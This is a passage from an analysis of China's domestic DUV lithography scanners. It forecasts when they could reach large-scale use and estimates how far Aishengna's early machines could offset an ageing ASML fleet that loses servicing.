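| Industry, late | ASML's first DUV tool (1991) to TSMC's 7nm (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first DUV tool, 2011 | 2038 |
| Product, early | ASML's 2007 machines to the 1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Product, late | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7nm (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

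The midpoints are 2035 for one method and 2034 to 2035 for the other. A Tom's Hardware headline presented the latest date, 2038, as the forecast. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw mostly on ASML's history and three of the four estimates end with TSMC's 7nm production in 2018. SMEE is also a poor stand-in for a project that Yuliangsheng's engineers seem to be leading.

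The July news changes the forecast very little. The AI Futures Project had already assumed that Yuliangsheng would have a machine like the 1950i on sale in 2027. If Aishengna's 2026 machines have reached that standard, China is a year ahead of the assumption, and the product method gives 2032 to 2035. If they are prototypes, that method's forecast stays the same. The industry method's forecast stays the same in either case because it counts from SMEE's early years.

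Chinese engineers could beat these dates. They know which of ASML's approaches worked, they have hundreds of its machines to study, and the state will fund work that has no commercial case. The AI Futures Project adds that AI could speed up some of the research, particularly software and simulation, and considers this a large source of uncertainty. Overlay depends heavily on correction software, so immersion scanners may benefit more than most hardware. However, inexperienced suppliers and fabs' reluctance to use inferior machines could slow them down.

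Other predictions are earlier. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in March that China would have fully indigenous DUV tools by 2030. Executives and academics from the Chinese chip industry have proposed a trial 7nm line using only Chinese equipment, apparently by the same year. Either could happen without contradicting a forecast of large-scale use in 2035, since ASML's 1980Di came three years before TSMC's 7nm production.

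Well before 2035, though, a Chinese scanner could take over 28nm work and free a 1980i for 7nm-class layers.

### Twenty-five Chinese machines against the losses

How much Aishengna's first 25 machines could produce depends mostly on their speed. The table scales down the 1980i's middle case of 120,000 passes a month, which is based on a rated speed of 275 wafers per hour.

| Assumption for each machine | Passes a month, each | Passes a month, all 25 | Equivalent 1980i scanners |
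|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wafers per hour | 2,200 | 55,000 | under 1 |
| A third of a 1980i's output | 40,000 | 1.0 million | 8 |
| 175 wafers per hour, an early 1950i | 76,000 | 1.9 million | 16 |
| Same output as a 1980i | 120,000 | 3.0 million | 25 |

The second row is the best one for planning. It corresponds to roughly 100 wafers per hour, the commercial minimum, and is optimistic for the machines' first two years. At that rate, the 25 machines could do the immersion work on 83,000 wafers of 28nm chips a month. That would free eight ASML scanners, which could handle 25,000 7nm-class wafers a month, about 4 percent of the current ceiling of 640,000.

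The Chinese machines would not make up for the loss of ASML's servicing. In the decay model, a fleet of 343 scanners that shrinks by 10 percent a year loses 34 in the first year, which removes 4.1 million passes a month. The Chinese machines would replace about a quarter of that. At 20 percent a year, the fleet loses 69 scanners and 8.2 million passes a month, and the Chinese machines would replace an eighth. If each new machine had a third of a 1980i's output, China would need about 100 a year to keep the fleet's capacity level at the lower rate and about 200 at the higher rate, but Aishengna plans 20 for 2027.

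Chinese production could come closer to replacing the lost scanners by 2030. Suppose it rises to 40 machines in 2028, 60 in 2029 and 80 in 2030, which would be very fast growth and bring the total to 205. If ASML's servicing ended in late May 2027, the fleet would have lost about 106 scanners by the end of 2030 at the lower rate and 186 at the higher one. At a third of a 1980i's output, the 205 machines would match the output of 68 scanners. At the early 1950i's speed they would match 130, enough to cover the smaller loss. But if each machine needed two years of testing, only the 65 delivered by the end of 2028 would be making chips by then, and they would match between 22 and 41 scanners.

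Overlay also limits how much work Chinese machines could take over. At today's output, machines with loose overlay could do the work of perhaps 40 scanners. Chinese-owned fabs use about 35 for 28nm logic and flash memory, and the less sensitive passes on SMIC's 7nm-class wafers take up about five more. To do more, the Chinese machines would have to print the layers of DRAM and 7nm-class chips that need tight overlay, where the ageing ASML scanners would be losing accuracy too.
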